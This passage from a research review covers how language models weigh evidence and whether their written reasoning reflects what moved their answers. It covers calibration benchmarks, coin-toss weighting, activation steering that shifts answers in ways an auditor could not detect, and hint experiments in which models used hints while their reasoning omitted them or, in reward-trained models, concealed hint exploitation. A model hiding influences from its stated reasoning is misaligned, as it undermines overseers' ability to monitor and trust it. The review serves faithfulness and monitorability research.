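Here $p_i$ is the forecast probability, and $o_i$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. For two pipes:

| Forecast of a leak | What the company finds | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | Leak | (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 |
| 30% | No leak | (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09 |

The Brier score for the pair is 0.065. A forecaster gets the best (lowest) expected score by stating the probability it believes.

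A model can be well calibrated and still update too little on evidence. Suppose again that one pipe in five leaks, and that the probability of a leak is 60% after a pressure drop and 10% after a normal reading. A model reads the gauge for every other pipe and answers 20% for the rest. It is perfectly calibrated, because the pipes to which it assigns 60%, 10% and 20% leak at those rates. But on average, it updates only half as much as the gauge readings justify. Its Brier score is 0.14, which is worse than the 0.12 of a model that always reads the gauge and better than the 0.16 of one that never does. On real questions, though, nobody knows the best achievable score, so an auditor can't tell from 0.14 alone that the model ignored evidence.

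### Sixteen pieces of biological evidence

*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* uses EDB-Bio, a benchmark that a team at the company Edison Scientific built from three kinds of published data: how drugs change gene activity in cancer cells, which genes cancer cells need to grow, and which genetic variants are associated with which human traits. In each episode, the model receives a hypothesis and up to 16 other results, but not the measurement that tests the hypothesis directly.

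In one episode, the hypothesis is that the melanoma drug encorafenib raises the activity of one gene in a line of stomach cancer cells. The evidence shows that the drug lowered the gene's activity in a lung cancer line and raised it in a skin cancer line. A different drug had no clear effect in the stomach line, and three more results are unrelated. The hidden experiment supported the hypothesis. A decrease would have counted against it, as would a small or statistically insignificant effect. The researchers selected the hypotheses so that half are supported, which means that always answering 50% is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.25.

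To track the model's beliefs, the researchers took 256 episodes from each field and asked for a probability with no evidence, then with the first item, then the first two, and so on up to all 16. Each question was a new prompt containing all the evidence so far. The change in log-odds from one answer to the next is the weight the model gave to the newest item. The researchers express this weight in decibans, the unit used in the pipe table. For example, a rise from 50% to 60% is about 1.8 decibans.

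The evaluation covered Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, both tested in July 2026; the open-weight model Qwen3-30B, with and without reasoning; and three versions of Ibis0, which is Qwen3 trained on episodes of this kind. Two Ibis0 versions state a probability and were rewarded for a low Brier score. The third, a classifier, outputs a number directly instead of writing text. The scores below come from a larger set of 6,000 episodes. "Ranking" is how often a model gives a supported hypothesis a higher probability than an unsupported one.

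| Model | Brier score | Brier score after rescaling | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, no reasoning | 0.334 | 0.232 | 66% |
| Qwen3, reasoning | 0.297 | 0.215 | 70% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.288 | 0.206 | 74% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.277 | 0.200 | 75% |
| Ibis0, reasoning | 0.207 | 0.206 | 73% |
| Ibis0, no reasoning | 0.193 | 0.192 | 77% |
| Ibis0, classifier | 0.177 | 0.171 | 82% |

All four untrained models scored worse than a constant guess of 50%, even though they often distinguished supported hypotheses from unsupported ones. Their probabilities were generally too low. This may be partly because real experiments of this kind seldom find a clear effect. Only about 9% of the drug measurements in the source data are significant, and a model whose estimates started near that rate would be well below the 50% that the researchers built into the test. Telling the models to start from 50% modestly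 improved their calibration but worsened their ranking.

Rescaling applies one multiplier and one offset to all of a model's log-odds in a field, fitted on half of the episodes and tested on the other half. It barely affects ranking, but it brought Opus 5 to 0.200, slightly better than the Ibis0 version that reasons. Most of the untrained models' deficit therefore came from the scale of their probabilities. Fitting the correction requires known outcomes, so it can't be used for a new kind of experiment.

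### Small total movement and oversized steps

After 16 items, every model assigned the correct answer a higher probability than it had at the start. Qwen3 without reasoning moved furthest towards the truth, by an average of 4.37 decibans, and Opus 5 moved least, by 1.39. These shifts would raise a probability of 50% to 73% and 58%, respectively.

The total doesn't show that Opus 5 pays too little attention to evidence. Qwen3 without reasoning had the worst Brier score, and much of the evidence deserved little weight. In the drug data, 88% of the items were statistically inconclusive. The total is also a net figure, so a model that moves 5 decibans towards the truth and then 4 away from it has a total of only 1.

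To check the size of individual steps, the researchers sorted each model's updates into five groups by weight. For each group, they calculated the odds that the hypothesis was supported and compared them with the odds after near-zero updates from similar starting beliefs. If a model raises its log-odds by 10 decibans, the actual odds of support should be 10 decibans higher too. The slope of the actual differences against the model's updates, β, should therefore be 1. Below 1, the updates are too large. (This is a different β from the memory parameter in the button game.)

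Every model had a slope below 1. Qwen3 without reasoning had a slope of 0.13, which means its updates were about eight times too large. Ibis0 without reasoning had a slope of 0.89, the only value that could plausibly be 1. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol fell between these two. So Opus 5 overreacted to individual items even though it moved little overall.

Each stated probability is a single sample, and random variation between samples adds movement unrelated to the outcome, which lowers the slope. This noise makes the overreaction of models that write their probabilities look somewhat larger than it is. The slope also leaves out updates of exactly zero, which make up 68% of the updates by Ibis0 without reasoning. Ibis0's slope of 0.89 in that setting therefore describes only the times it changed its probability, and can't show whether it should have done so the other times.

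### Accurate answers from unreliable steps

The Ibis0 classifier has the best Brier score and the best ranking, but its slope is only 0.41. When its log-odds are 10 decibans higher, the actual odds of support are only about 4 decibans higher. Sampling noise can't explain the low slope, because the classifier always gives the same output for the same prompt.

The classifier also did worst on the test of evidence order. Putting one compelling item first instead of later raised its estimate by 1.01 decibans, enough to move it from 50% to 56%. The effect was 0.69 decibans for Qwen3 without reasoning and 0.20 with it. Opus 5 slightly favoured later positions, by 0.27 decibans, and GPT-5.6 Sol showed no clear preference. These effects are smaller than those Fitch measured in a small model. Reasoning shifted the preference away from the first position by about half a deciban in both Qwen3 and Ibis0.

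A related test of coherence compared the classifier's response to a supporting result and its mirror image together with the sum of its responses to each alone. The two differed by 4.16 decibans. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the difference was 0.26 decibans, but its Brier score was much worse.

A model can be accurate despite such steps if its errors cancel, as the wrong weights did in the pipe example, or if it gets the answer from something other than the evidence. On the genetic data, the classifier gave the correct answer an average probability of 73% before it saw any evidence, and all 16 items added only 5 percentage points. The researchers attribute the high starting probability to nearby variants that tend to be inherited together, so training on one gives information about another. A classifier they trained without any genetic data had a Brier score of 0.299 on the genetic questions, worse than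 always answering 50%.

The steps can also be judged by how well they agree with experts. Biologists ranked the types of evidence by relevance, for example putting the same drug in another cell line above a different drug in the same line. Ibis0 without reasoning followed this ranking more closely than the classifier did in all three fields, although its final answers were less accurate. Opus 5 gave unusually high weight to summaries of a drug's overall effect on the genome, compared with measurements of the gene in question. The researchers leave open whether this is a mistake by the model or a flaw in the experts' ranking.

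The choice of measure also affects whether better beliefs appear to lead to better experiments. The researchers used Ibis0 to choose experiments whose results were expected to reduce uncertainty most. The first experiment chosen this way yielded 0.155 bits of information, compared with 0.062 for the best model asked to choose directly. (A 50% belief contains one bit of uncertainty.) But they measured information by how much more certain the classifier became, and it updates too strongly. When scored by the probability given to the correct answer, the method did only slightly better than Opus 5 choosing directly.

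### Step size in poker

Ilanyan and Jain report more extreme oversized steps in Llama 3.1 70B, a 2024 model. During the betting in a poker hand, the model's beliefs about the opponent's cards changed three to six times as much as Bayes' rule required. The changes were almost unrelated to the strength of the evidence, with a correlation of about 0.06. The model gave a 17% probability that the opponent held a very weak hand, while the reference calculation gave 66%.

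A model whose updates are all nearly the same size will overreact to weak evidence and may underreact to strong evidence, so multiplying every update by the same factor won't correct it. These figures compare the model with a calculated posterior, not with the cards opponents actually held. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) also studied poker, along with other games of hidden information, using Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and gpt-oss. The models' belief updates drifted further from Bayes' rule as a game was repeated, and the models often failed to choose the best move given their beliefs.

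### Conflicting and irrelevant evidence

Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, tested how wrong or irrelevant evidence affects models' confidence and accuracy. They used two models from the first half of 2024, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. For each question, they replaced the original supporting passage with one that contradicted it, one from an unrelated question, or the original followed by sentences that contradicted half of it. The figures below show average stated confidence and accuracy, in per cent, on school science questions. The GPT-4o results cover only 200 questions.

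| Passage in the prompt | GPT-3.5 confidence | GPT-3.5 accuracy | GPT-4o confidence | GPT-4o accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1 | 67.0 | 92.5 | 73.0 |
| Original | 94.3 | 84.1 | 98.6 | 91.5 |
| Conflicting | 82.7 | 57.2 | 87.5 | 67.5 |
| Original plus conflicting | 94.5 | 84.7 | 97.7 | 90.5 |
| Irrelevant | 71.4 | 53.0 | 86.1 | 70.0 |

An irrelevant passage lowered GPT-3.5's confidence and accuracy by about 14 points each, though it should have changed neither. A conflicting passage lowered its accuracy by 10 points but its confidence by only 2. On arithmetic word problems, incorrect intermediate steps raised GPT-3.5's confidence from 74% to 93% while its accuracy fell from 8% to 2%.

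The models did as well with the original passage followed by contradictions as with the original alone. They may have identified the correct statements from what they had learned in training, in which case ignoring the contradictions was sensible.

These numbers measure a model's confidence in whatever answer it gives, and the passage can change that answer, so they are not quite belief updates. In one of the paper's examples, a passage makes the model switch from "mitochondria" to "chloroplasts" with 80% confidence. Its belief in "mitochondria" has fallen a lot, but average confidence has hardly changed. EDB-Bio avoids this problem by asking about the same hypothesis every time. Kim and colleagues also found that more reputable sources and better-controlled experiments led to higher stated confidence, though not always to more accurate answers. Given the age of the models, it is better to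 test whether irrelevant text causes the same drop in current systems than to assume it does.

### Adding up evidence scores in forecasts

In forecasting, a model usually has to find the evidence as well as weigh it. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) describes a program in which a model searches the web or looks up data for up to ten steps. After each step, the model rewrites a short summary containing a probability, the main evidence on each side and the open questions. On 400 past questions, the program using Gemini 3.1 Pro outperformed a baseline made of market prices and historical frequencies, although its gain on the market questions alone was not statistically significant. Searches can reveal the answers to past questions. A second model checked for this and found information from after the forecast date in 1.5% of the results that had passed the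 program's filters.

The program lets the model choose each new probability. Murphy compared this with an explicit sum on 80 of the questions, using the same sequence of search results. For each result, Gemini 3 Flash rated from 0 to 10 how typical the text would be if the event were going to happen. In a separate call, it gave the same rating for a world in which the event doesn't happen. The program turned the ratings $r(1)$ and $r(0)$ into a weight and added the weights to the starting log-odds:

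$$\lambda_t = \log\frac{r_t(1)+0.5}{r_t(0)+0.5}, \qquad \text{final log-odds} = \text{starting log-odds} + \alpha\sum_t \lambda_t$$

Ratings of 8 and 3 give a ratio of 8.5/3.5, or 2.4. With α = 1, this ratio raises a belief from 50% to 71%. Setting α below 1 shrinks every weight to offset double counting when search results repeat one another. With α = 0.35, the same ratings raise the belief to only 58%.

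Asking the model for the logarithm of the ratio in a single call worked worse in every comparison. The weights were too large and often had the wrong sign, so evidence for an event counted against it. Murphy's rationale for separate calls is that models judge how typical a text is more naturally than they estimate its probability, and that rating one hypothesis at a time keeps the task from becoming a choice between the two.

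Even so, the explicit sum did worse than the model's own updating. Scores are on the Brier Index, 100 × (1 − √Brier score), where always answering 50% scores 50 and perfect forecasts score 100.

| Method | Best α | Brier Index |
|---|---|---|
| Starting probability (market price or 50%) | | 63.1 |
| Sum, rating each full text on its own | 0.05 | 63.1 |
| Sum, rating each full text in light of the search query and evidence summary | 0.35 | 64.9 |
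| Sum, rating a condensed text in light of the query, evidence summary and earlier texts | 0.35 | 65.7 |
| Model's own updating | | 70.4 |

When the model rated each full text on its own, the best α was so close to zero that the texts added almost nothing to the program's forecasts. Ratings improved when the model knew what earlier searches had found, as one would expect if repetition was part of the problem. Murphy chose each α on the same 80 questions used for scoring, which favours the sum, but the sum still lost by more than 4 points. The result agrees with Chen and colleagues' finding that a model's direct updates can outperform an exact calculation from its stated likelihoods. It doesn't show that the direct updates are sound, because a typicality rating is only a rough substitute for a likelihood, and a stronger model than Flash might have given better ratings.

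A single outcome can establish little about the reasoning steps, as one question from outside this comparison shows. The question was whether the website WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025, and it did not. In one of five runs, the model began at 50% and fell to 5% after reading that attempts to rename places usually fail. It rose to 65% after finding that the US president had ordered the change and Google Maps had adopted it, and stayed there for several steps. It then submitted 28%, on the grounds that the site uses fixed map images that take years to update. The 5% estimate was the closest of these to the outcome, although the model gave it before finding the order. Murphy attributes the final drop to concerns that were already present but that the model had not yet combined, so a record of every search result would not show why the estimate changed at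 that point.

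## Comparing the written reasoning with what moved the answer

The written reasoning in the WorldAtlas forecast might explain the model's final drop, if the considerations in the text are the ones that changed the answer. Checking this requires separately measuring how much each piece of evidence influenced the answer, then comparing those measurements with the text. The coin experiments by Li and colleagues come closest to this so far.

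### What a 50% belief is worth

Suppose one person has seen one head in two tosses of an unfamiliar coin, and another has seen twenty heads in forty. If every rate of heads was equally probable at the start, both should give the next toss a 50% chance of heads. If it comes up heads, the first person should move to 3/5, or 60%, and the second only to 22/43, or 51%. Li and colleagues define a belief's content as its current prediction and its weight as the number of new observations it is worth. Weight here is counted in tosses, not decibans, and for an ideal observer it equals the number of tosses already seen.

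A single prediction can't reveal the weight, so the team added new tosses and measured how far the prediction moved. They varied the share of heads in the old tosses and, separately, in the new ones. For 64 old tosses and 16 new ones, an ideal observer would give these probabilities of heads:

| Old tosses | New tosses 25% heads | New tosses 75% heads |
|---|---|---|
| 25% heads | 25.6% | 35.4% |
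| 75% heads | 64.6% | 74.4% |

Changing the old tosses moves the answer by 39 points, and changing the new ones moves it by 9.8. The old evidence therefore counts four times as much as 16 tosses, which makes it worth 64. In general:

$$w = m\,\frac{a}{S}$$

Here $m$ is the number of new tosses, $a$ is how far the answer moves for a given change in the old share of heads, and $S$ is how far it moves for the same change in the new share. If a model's answer moved by 25 points with the old tosses and 20 with the new ones, its belief would be worth only 20 tosses. If a model pulls all its answers towards 50%, both movements shrink by the same factor, so their ratio doesn't change.

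### The same tosses, listed and summarised

The team presented the old evidence either as a list of outcomes or as a summary, such as "16 heads and 48 tails". These contain the same information about the coin. They tested nine open-weight models with 8 to 397 billion parameters and asked either how many heads to expect in the next 100 tosses or how probable heads was on the next toss. An ideal observer would treat the evidence as worth 64 tosses in every column of this table, which shows five of the models answering without written reasoning:

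| Model | Listed, next 100 | Summarised, next 100 | Listed, next toss | Summarised, next toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 24 | 128 | 53 | 42 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 38 | 151 | 28 | 107 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 28 | 37 | 23 | 21 |
| Qwen3-235B | 34 | 100 | 28 | 32 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 20 | 9 | 27 | 25 |

The nine models gave 64 tosses the weight of 20 to 53 tosses when they were listed and 9 to 151 when summarised. The largest models were no closer to 64 than the smallest.

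A simpler comparison gave similar results. The team picked lists and summaries of 64 tosses that led a model to almost the same estimate, then added the same 16 tosses to both. In four of the six smaller models, the summary-based estimate then moved 1.6 to 2.2 times as far as the list-based one. In Qwen3.8-27B, the list-based estimate moved 2.5 times as far as the summary-based one. An auditor who compared only the first estimates would have concluded that the two forms of evidence had the same effect.

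The effect of new tosses also depended on layout. Llama-3.1-8B's next-token prediction didn't change when the new tosses continued on the same line as the old ones, but it moved nearly twice as much as it should have when they were on a separate line. Liu and colleagues found a related effect when they split one document into several records.

Li and colleagues propose that these models re-estimate the amount of evidence behind a belief from the text each time they answer, rather than storing a count. If so, a model that writes the counts into its chain of thought should get the weight right, because it can then read them from the text.

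### Rebuilding the calculation from the text

The team tested this with reasoning switched on in Qwen3.8-27B, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3.5-122B. The 64 tosses were worth 58 to 67, whether listed or summarised. When the models answered directly, the tosses had been worth 17 to 30 as a list and 16 to 107 as a summary.

The written reasoning shows how the models reached their answers. In one example, Qwen3-32B takes 7 heads from 16 old tosses and 4 from 16 new ones, adds them to get 11 in 32, and answers 34%, so a reader can redo every step. Depending on the model and the form of the evidence, 83% to 100% of the traces stated the old counts. Depending on the model, 94% to 99% added the old and new counts and calculated one proportion from the total. These percentages come from 3,842 traces, which the team classified with fixed rules. The team also checked 32 traces by hand and found that the rules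 had correctly identified whether the trace added the counts in 30 of them.

The most convincing evidence comes from traces with counting mistakes. In one, Qwen3-32B counts 26 heads in a record that has 27, and answers 41% instead of 42%. When the written and true counts implied different answers, the answer matched the written count in 179 of 183 traces from Qwen3.8-27B and 33 of 38 from Qwen3-32B. (Qwen3.5-122B often counted several times in one trace, so the team couldn't tell which count it had settled on.) This suggests that the models based their answers on the written counts. But these mistakes arose naturally, and a model that misread the tosses might have used the same wrong number in its text and its answer without the answer depending on the text. Ruling that out requires changing the written count on purpose.

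When the written reasoning is wrong, following it makes the answer less accurate. After a list of 64 tosses, 64% to 79% of the reasoned answers matched the true counts, compared with 94% to 99% after a summary. In a separate test, the team asked Qwen3.8-27B to state a count, without reasoning, before it gave its estimate, and the count was correct only 7% of the time. Stating the count made the estimate easier to trace but less accurate. For every 10-point rise in the true share of heads, the estimate rose by only 6.8 points with the count, compared with 9.7 points without it.

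Coins are also unusually easy to reconstruct, because the counts contain everything relevant. When the evidence was a claim about the coin's rate from a source with a stated track record, there was nothing to count, and the models chose different rules:

- Qwen3.8-27B ignored the source and answered from the new tosses in 54% of 896 traces.
- Qwen3-32B most often calculated the probability that the source was right, in 46% of 112 traces.
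- Qwen3.5-122B mixed the claim with the tosses according to the source's accuracy in 47% of 112 traces, and used only the tosses in 43%.

The text still shows which rule a model applied on a given occasion, but the source's average weight of 3 to 9 tosses does not describe any of these rules.

Some of the strongest commercial models did well with little or no visible reasoning. With reasoning switched off, Gemini 4 Argon treated 64 tosses as worth 58 to 64, whether they were listed or summarized. Claude Opus 5.5 treated them as worth 66, after brief reasoning that users can't switch off. GPT-6 Sol, also without reasoning, treated them as worth 67 to 72 when they were listed but only 39 to 49 when they were summarized. Outsiders can't inspect how these models arrive at their answers, so the re-reading explanation remains untested on these models.

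### Steering an answer without its evidence

If a model recovers the weight of a belief from the text, changing its activations should be a hard way to give it a firmly held belief. The results from the two 8-billion-parameter models fit this prediction, since sixteen new tosses removed most of the shift caused by the steering vector. The shift also stayed within one readout. Adding the vector instead of subtracting it changed Qwen3-8B's stated estimate by at most 5 points, while a similar difference between genuine records changed it by 21 points.

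Li and colleagues then tried to make the models give a short record the weight of a long one. They computed the average difference between the activations for records of 64 and 8 tosses and added it to the activations for a record of 8. In Llama-3.1-8B, the short record still counted as 3 to 5 tosses, while a genuine record of 64 counted as 17. In Qwen3.8-27B, the figures were 2 to 3 and 21. Copying the activations from the end of a long record into a short one didn't increase its weight either.

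Qwen3.8-27B is a problem for a simple version of the account. After sixteen tosses, it kept 34% to 61% of the steered shift, compared with 29% of the effect of genuine records. Three-quarters of its layers carry information forward in a running state instead of looking back at earlier text. This may explain the difference, but the team steered no other model of this kind.

The vector's effect also depends on how the researchers apply it. When they kept it in place at every position in Llama-3.1-8B, it added a fixed amount to the log-odds that new evidence did not remove. An auditor could not detect this change from the prompt or the tosses. The researchers steered only models that answered directly, so their results don't show whether a chain of thought would have hidden the shift behind a plausible calculation.

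### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

The coin prompts gave the models a calculation to do and no answer to copy, whereas hint experiments suggest an answer. The researcher asks a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with a cue that points to a particular option. If the model switches to that option, the researcher checks whether the reasoning mentions the cue.

Turpin, Michael and colleagues introduced the method for chains of thought in 2023, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They added biasing features to prompts, such as a suggested answer, and found that these shifted the models' answers but the written reasoning did not mention them. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes later work in which reasoning models used a hint in a question while writing that they saw none.

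*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Yanda Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to reasoning models. When a hint changed their answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Models that learned to exploit hints for reward through reinforcement learning mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the experiment with 12 open-weight reasoning models and 498 questions. Each hint pointed to a wrong answer. The five kinds of text hint changed the answer to the suggested one in 10,276 of 29,880 attempts, about a third. Claude Sonnet 4 classified the reasoning as dependent on the hint in 7,161 of those cases, or 69.7%. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, with no clear relation to model size. In a second method, Young counted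 a keyword match as an acknowledgement and had three other models classify the remaining cases.

| What the hint claimed | Answers changed | Acknowledged (Sonnet 4) | Acknowledged (keywords and panel) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Metadata lists this answer as correct | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
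| The automated grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone took this answer from the key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The two methods differ most on the professor, probably because they measure different things. A trace that notes the professor's opinion, works through the question and ends on the same answer passes the keyword check because it contains the keyword. Sonnet 4 had to judge whether the reasoning relied on the professor, and it apparently rejected many such traces. Reliance is the more useful standard for an audit, since a list of cues is of little help without knowing how much each one affected the answer, but it is also much harder to judge from text.

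Chance may account for some of the missing acknowledgements. Young ran each question once with each hint and once without, and a model can switch to the suggested answer for reasons unrelated to the hint. A sixth manipulation, which only moved the suggested answer to the first position, produced 186 switches. If a similar number of the 650 switches in the first row were unrelated to the hint, the acknowledgement rate for that row would be about 50% instead of 35.5%. Even on this rough estimate, hundreds of influenced answers would still have no acknowledgement.

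The absolute rates depend on the set-up. Young found a rate of 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, almost twice the earlier 39%, and suggests that the hints were more explicit, the judge was more lenient or the model had changed. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) supports the more modest conclusion that reasoning models mention cues significantly more often than other models, even after a correction for false positives. Newer models aren't necessarily easier to monitor, however. In September 2026, OpenAI reported reduced monitorability in GPT-6 Astra.

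It also matters which text the auditor can see. In a keyword count, Young found references to the hint in about 87.5% of reasoning traces but only 28.6% of final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young interprets the gap as suppression, although a short final answer would leave out most of the reasoning anyway. Under either explanation, someone who reads only the final answer would miss most of the references.

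### Whether an omission makes the calculation false

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* against treating every omitted hint as a sign of unfaithful reasoning. A short text can't describe everything a model computes, so the omission may only show that the text is incomplete. They repeated the hint test on three small models, and at least 80% of the changed answers came with reasoning that didn't mention the hint. But in many settings, removing that reasoning changed more than a fifth of the answers, so the text had affected those answers even though it left out the hint.

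They also sampled 128 responses per question and measured how often at least one of $k$ responses mentioned the hint. If each response mentions it with probability $p$, this is:

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

When the hint was a professor's suggestion, Gemma 3 4B mentioned it at least once in 16 responses nearly 90% of the time, while the other two models stayed below 50%. Zaman and Srivastava take the increase with more responses as a sign that the written reasoning is incomplete. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because a model that mentions the hint in only 13% of its responses would have an 89% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16, and an auditor usually has only one response to read. When hints were in metadata or visual markings, the reasoning rarely mentioned them even with extra responses.

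The pipe example shows how far the objection holds. Suppose the clerk copied the gauge reading into the log, so the correct answer is 43%, and the prompt mentions the engineer's estimate of 60%. The model multiplies by 6, 2 and 0.5, reaches 60%, and doesn't mention the engineer. If deleting the engineer's remark lowers the answer to 43%, the remark influenced the answer, but it could have done so in two ways. The model may have taken 60% from the engineer and written ratios to fit. Or the remark may have led it to count the log entry as independent evidence, in which case the answer did follow from the ratios. *Thought Branches* (2025) describes similar possibilities, including a subtle bias that builds up mostly unmentioned, and distinguishes between them by resampling the reasoning from different points.

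In the second case, the model really does use the calculation, so it would be a mistake to call it false. Zaman and Srivastava report that hints the text never mentions can act partly through the text. The objection is therefore a sound warning about what a hint test proves, but it does less to defend the text as an account of the evidence. In both cases, a reader would conclude that the log entry had doubled the odds on its own merits, when the model counted it only because of the engineer. An incomplete text can give every cue the wrong weight even if the model used every step in it.

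### Contradictory answers without a hint

Hints are artificial, and a model might behave differently without one. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) looked for unmentioned influences on models' answers to ordinary factual questions. They asked models whether one thing was larger, later or further south than another, then swapped the two in a separate prompt, so that exactly one version should get a "yes".

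Asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly said no in 198 of 200 responses. Asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it wrongly said no in 126 of 200. Two of these responses gave arguments that look acceptable separately but not together. One answered the first question by comparing hemispheres, and the other answered the second by arguing that places on different continents can't meaningfully be south of each other.

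The researchers tested 15 frontier models from 2024 and 2025, plus one model without assistant training, on 4,834 such pairs, collecting ten responses to each question. They counted a pair as unfaithful only if the model's accuracy differed by at least 50 percentage points between the two versions, the model leaned towards "yes" or "no" on similar questions, and it did worse on the version where that lean favoured the wrong answer. GPT-4o mini had the highest rate, at 13.5%. The rate was 0.37% for DeepSeek R1, 0.14% (7 pairs) for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 0.04% (2 pairs) for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short reasoning budget.

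Claude 3.7 Sonnet therefore looks almost perfectly faithful here, although it failed to mention three-quarters of the influential hints in the 2025 experiment. The rates have different denominators. Hint experiments count only answers that an outside influence has already changed, while Arcuschin and colleagues count all pairs, including the many that a model answers correctly. A rate of 0.04% suggests that this problem is rare in simple comparisons, but it doesn't measure how often the model would disclose an influence that was present.

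A contradictory pair also doesn't prove that the model chose its answer first and justified it afterwards. Reversing a question could change which facts the model recalls, and different facts can lead to different answers even when the written reasoning is faithful. Arcuschin and colleagues consider this explanation less plausible because the mistakes are consistently biased in one direction, and because probes detected part of that bias in the activations before the reasoning began. They describe the evidence as preliminary.

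### Stated reasons and measured weights

Hint experiments and reversed questions show that something moved an answer, but they don't measure how much each ordinary cue contributed. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, estimated those contributions from many choices between two drugs, policies or software systems. Each option had four attributes, such as efficacy, adherence, safety and durability, each rated low, medium or high. The model chose an option and named the attribute that mattered most.

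From the choices on 400 training problems, the researchers fitted a weight for each attribute on the log-odds scale:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \sum_f \beta_f d_f$$

Here $p$ is the probability of choosing option A, $d_f$ is how many levels better A is on attribute $f$, and $\beta_f$ is the weight of one level. Suppose the weights per level are 0.5 for efficacy, 0.7 for adherence and 0.9 for safety, and $\beta_0$ is zero. Drug A is two levels better on efficacy, one better on adherence and one worse on safety. The contributions are 1.0, 0.7 and −0.9, which add up to 0.8 and give a 69% chance of choosing A. Efficacy contributes most, even though safety has the largest weight per level.

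On 100 new problems in each theme, the fitted weights predicted 80.4% of the choices. In 61.0% of cases, the attribute a model named was the one with the largest fitted contribution. The tests covered GPT-5 mini, GPT-5 nano, Qwen3-14B and Ministral 3 14B, each with and without reasoning.

The 61% match rate probably understates how accurate the stated reasons are. The researchers identified the main attribute from the choice that the weights predicted, even when the model chose the other option. In those cases, the calculation picks an attribute that favours the rejected option, which the model is unlikely to give as its reason. If none of the wrongly predicted choices produced a match, the rate among the others would be about 76%. When the researchers used the model's actual choice, the stated and fitted attributes still disagreed more often in near ties, with a disagreement rate of 42%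 in the quarter of cases where the top two contributions were closest and 11% in the quarter where they were furthest apart.

A removal test showed that some of the disagreement was real. Freedman and Toni took 314 cases in which the attribute the model named differed from the one with the largest fitted contribution, and deleted one or the other from the prompt. Deleting the attribute with the largest fitted contribution changed the choice in 186 cases (59%), while deleting the named attribute changed it in 113 (36%). The named attribute therefore often had some influence, but usually less than the other.

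The study compares the weights with a single stated attribute, not with the reasoning before it, so it doesn't test chains of thought directly. Reasoning first brought the stated attribute closer to the fitted one in all nine comparisons for the GPT and Qwen models. It had the opposite effect in all three for Ministral, whose reasoning version is a separately trained model. Even where reasoning helped, the match ranged from 55% to 85%.

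Where the stated and fitted reasons disagree, the removal test supports the fitted ones. But fitting them took 1,600 prompts per theme, all built from the same four attributes. A hospital or bank that puts thousands of similar cases to a model could fit reasons this way. Someone with a single forecast could delete one cue at a time and see whether the answer changes, but couldn't estimate general weights to compare with the model's explanation.

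## Experiments that edit the written reasoning

To test whether a model uses the sentence it wrote about the maintenance log, researchers keep the prompt unchanged, edit the chain of thought and check whether the answer changes. Deleting the log from the prompt shows only whether the model uses the log itself. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (Jia and Mu, 2026) traces two of these edits, forcing an early answer and removing steps, to *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham et al., 2023).

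### Four edits to one trace

Suppose a model writes this about the pipe:

1. One call in five is a real leak, so the odds start at 0.25.
2. The pressure drop multiplies them by 6, giving 1.5.
3. The log entry multiplies them by 2, giving 3.
4. The dry ground halves them, giving 1.5.
5. Odds of 1.5 are a probability of 60%.

If a researcher cuts the trace after sentence 3 and forces an answer, a model that works from its text should answer 75%, because the odds at that point are 3 to 1. If it answers 60%, it has used the dry ground mentioned in the prompt without writing about it, so it can reach that answer without sentences 4 and 5, though it may still have used them in the full run. A different answer isn't conclusive either, because a model stopped in the middle of a calculation may guess.

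Deleting only sentence 3 will probably leave the answer at 60%, since sentence 5 states the result. The log entry can still have mattered, because the later sentences already include its effect. To remove that effect too, the researcher can delete sentences 4 and 5 as well and let the model continue from sentence 2. A model that relies on its text then skips the log entry and ends at 43%, but another model might use the entry in the prompt to write the missing step again.

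The researcher can also replace sentence 3 with a false one, "The log entry multiplies them by 4, giving 6", and let the model write the rest. An answer of 75% is good evidence that the model calculates from the written numbers. An answer of 60% could mean that the model ignored the sentence or that it corrected the mistake, possibly without mentioning it.

Resampling uses only text that the model writes. The researcher cuts the trace just before sentence 3 and has the model finish it 100 times, then cuts it just after sentence 3 and repeats the process. Some of the first 100 continuations will have a different third sentence, such as a remark that the clerk may have copied the gauge. If 90% of the continuations with the original sentence conclude that the pipe is leaking, and only 50% of those with a different sentence do, the original sentence made that verdict much more likely. If the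 two rates are equal, the sentence may not matter, or the model may reach the same verdict through other reasoning.

### The drop in log-probability

A simple count of changed answers misses edits that make an answer less probable without changing it. Swaroop, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *LIFT*, therefore measure how far an edit lowers the log-probability of the original answer:

$$s_i = \log p(a \mid q, r) - \log p(a \mid q, r^{(i)})$$

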